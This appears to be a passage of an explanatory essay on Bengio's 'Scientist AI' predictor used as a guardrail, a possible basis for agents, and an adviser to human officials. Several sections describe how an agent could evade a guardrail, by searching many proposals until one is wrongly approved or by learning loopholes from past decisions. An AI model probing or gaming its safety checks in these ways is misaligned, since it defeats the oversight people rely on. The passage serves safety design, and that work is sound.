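The ministry can take simpler precautions. Cutting the list from 1,000 policies to 10 halves the average overestimate, though it may remove the best policy. The ministry can also run a trial of the leading candidates, because new evidence should not repeat the errors that inflated their estimates. Asking the same predictor again would not help, since it would probably make the same mistake. Another reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends examining the most promising options most closely, then lowering their estimates to account for the remaining uncertainty.

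### Guardrails

A guardrail uses the predictor more narrowly, to decide whether a proposed action would raise the risk of a specified harm so much that it should be blocked. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes a patch for a software weakness. The predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding code would compare these probabilities with safety limits that people set in advance.

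The table uses Bengio and colleagues' log-odds rule with a threshold of 0.69, so the guardrail blocks any action that at least doubles the odds of the harm.

| Chance of harm if the system holds back | Chance of harm if it acts | Increase in log-odds | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.41 | Allow |
| 1% | 3% | 1.12 | Block |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1.10 | Block |
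| 40% | 55% | 0.61 | Allow |

This measure makes the guardrail stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. The guardrail blocks an action that adds two chances in a million but allows one that adds 15 percentage points. That may suit a catastrophe that nobody should make even slightly more likely, but it is a poor rule for an epidemic that is already likely, so the designers need to choose the threshold for each harm. Bengio and colleagues also round probabilities very close to 0 or 1 to a fixed limit to avoid infinite log-odds. If the lower limit were above three in a million, the guardrail would miss the increase in the third row.

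Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should decide the threshold, which should depend on the kind of harm. Lu and Bengio also leave people to set the goals, the unacceptable harms, the risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval. In practice, whoever configures the system will make these choices unless a law requires otherwise.

The designers also define the harm, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the definition may be imperfect. Designers can write it in ordinary language, and the predictor can account for several meanings. Suppose the definition is "serious damage to children's education", and the ministry proposes closing schools for a month. If the predictor assigns a 40% probability to the phrase covering a closure of that length, its estimate of harm will be high and the guardrail will probably block the plan. Accounting for several meanings helps when a definition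 is vague, but not when it leaves out a harm entirely, because no interpretation will include that harm.

Blocking an action also has consequences. If a guardrail blocks a vaccination campaign, for example, children remain unprotected. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that designers of AI agents need a safe default action for when the guardrail rejects a proposal.

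Searching many options is also a problem when an agent looks for actions that a guardrail will approve. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions. An agent that proposes a single harmful action has a 0.1% chance of getting it approved. If the agent can try 1,000 different ones and the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved rises to 63%.

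Bengio raised this danger in the interview, saying that an agent trained by reinforcement learning might learn from the guardrail's past decisions and find loopholes, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. He suggests having the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject proposals when reliability is low. He also suggests training the agent and the guardrail together, to keep the agent away from areas where the guardrail is uncertain.

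Bengio expects the predictor to be used first as a guardrail, added to the monitors that companies already run on their agents. In that use, the predictor and the agents can't be trained together, because the companies have already trained the agents separately, often by reinforcement learning. The guardrail could still stop many harmful actions, particularly if the agent gets few attempts and never learns why a proposal failed.

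### Bengio's clarification about agents

In the April 2026 interview, Wiblin said he had thought the central idea was that Scientist AI is not an agent. Bengio replied that he could have explained the plan better. He had concentrated on predictors without hidden goals, but there is demand for agents, and he now intends to build one on the same principles once the guardrail is ready. The predictor would answer what he calls "agentic questions", such as how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A system could then choose actions by comparing the answers.

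Wiblin pointed out that critics saw a weakness in how easily people could turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio agreed that the agent would work roughly that way, but he thinks the agent can keep the predictor's safety guarantees. He also described the guardrail as a kind of agent, since it makes a choice and has one goal, to avoid dangerous actions.

Developers can keep much of the separation between predicting and choosing by leaving the predictor unchanged and writing the rule for choosing actions as ordinary code. People can then read and change the goal, and they can ask the predictor about the agent's plans knowing that training never rewarded it for the plans' success. These advantages shrink if a language model writes the list of possible actions, because the model may have aims that do not appear in the code, and a biased list can steer the result even if the scoring is honest.

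In Lu and Bengio's design, agency comes from the scaffold, which receives a goal, makes plans and proposes actions. Another layer of software controls the scaffold's tools, permissions and network connections. This layer can approve an action, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. Lu and Bengio also recommend independent checks and monitoring that the agent cannot detect, so its safety doesn't depend on the predictor alone.

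In the interview, Bengio described a closer combination, in which the same network would serve as both agent and guardrail, answering questions about which action to take and about the probability of harm. Developers would modify the network's training so that it could do both. Some of the skill of pursuing goals would then be in the network's weights, which nobody can read the way they could read a rule in code. People would have to trust that the training had kept the two kinds of answer from influencing each other.

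Bengio says the mathematics behind the predictor's safety also works for this agent. But the published safety theorem does not cover agents built on the predictor, so it is not evidence that such an agent is safe.

### Leaving the choice to people

The ministry could instead keep the predictor as an adviser and let officials decide. An official would see at once that abolishing the testing programme does not prevent an epidemic, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. She would also compare a handful of policies rather than thousands, so the optimizer's curse would be weaker. Code, however, applies the same values to every case, works much faster, and lets outsiders check the rule before anyone uses it, but a mistake in the code affects every decision until somebody notices it.

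An official is a safeguard only if she is willing to disagree. If she approves whatever is at the top of the list, the ministry has the same agent as before, only slightly slower. Deferring can be sensible when the model forecasts better than she does, so how much she should defer depends partly on the model's accuracy.

AI forecasts were good in 2025, though still behind those of the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests models on questions about events that have not yet happened. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The original GPT-4 had scored 0.131, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters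 in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Stronger results in mathematics or programming would not confirm this projection.

A good average score may also hide weakness on the questions that matter most to a ministry. Benchmarks need questions that resolve soon and have clear answers. They mostly test predictions of what will happen, but the ministry needs to know what would happen under policies it may never adopt.

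Some evidence suggests that AI advice improves people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people a language model to consult while they answered forecasting questions. Those with a more capable assistant were about a quarter more accurate than those with a basic one. This held even when the researchers had told the more capable assistant to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the usual frequencies of similar events. A well-instructed assistant appeared to help more than the flawed one only after the researchers excluded one unusual question. The experiment did not measure the decisions people might base on their forecasts.

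Studies of decisions are less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments used older and narrower systems than today's language models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

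Explanations do not reliably help people tell good advice from bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Those explanations mostly highlighted or gave reasons for an answer. A breakdown like the one for the two hospitals, with a probability for each assumption, gives officials more to check. Researchers could test whether it improves their decisions by giving some officials only the 72%, others the full breakdown, and others a breakdown with a deliberate mistake.

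The ministry could meanwhile ask officials to write down their own estimates and values before they see the model's answer. It could also record when they overrule the model and how those decisions turn out. Officials who never overrule the model add little protection. If their overrides usually make things worse, the ministry should let them overrule the model only when they can name a fact or a value that it left out.
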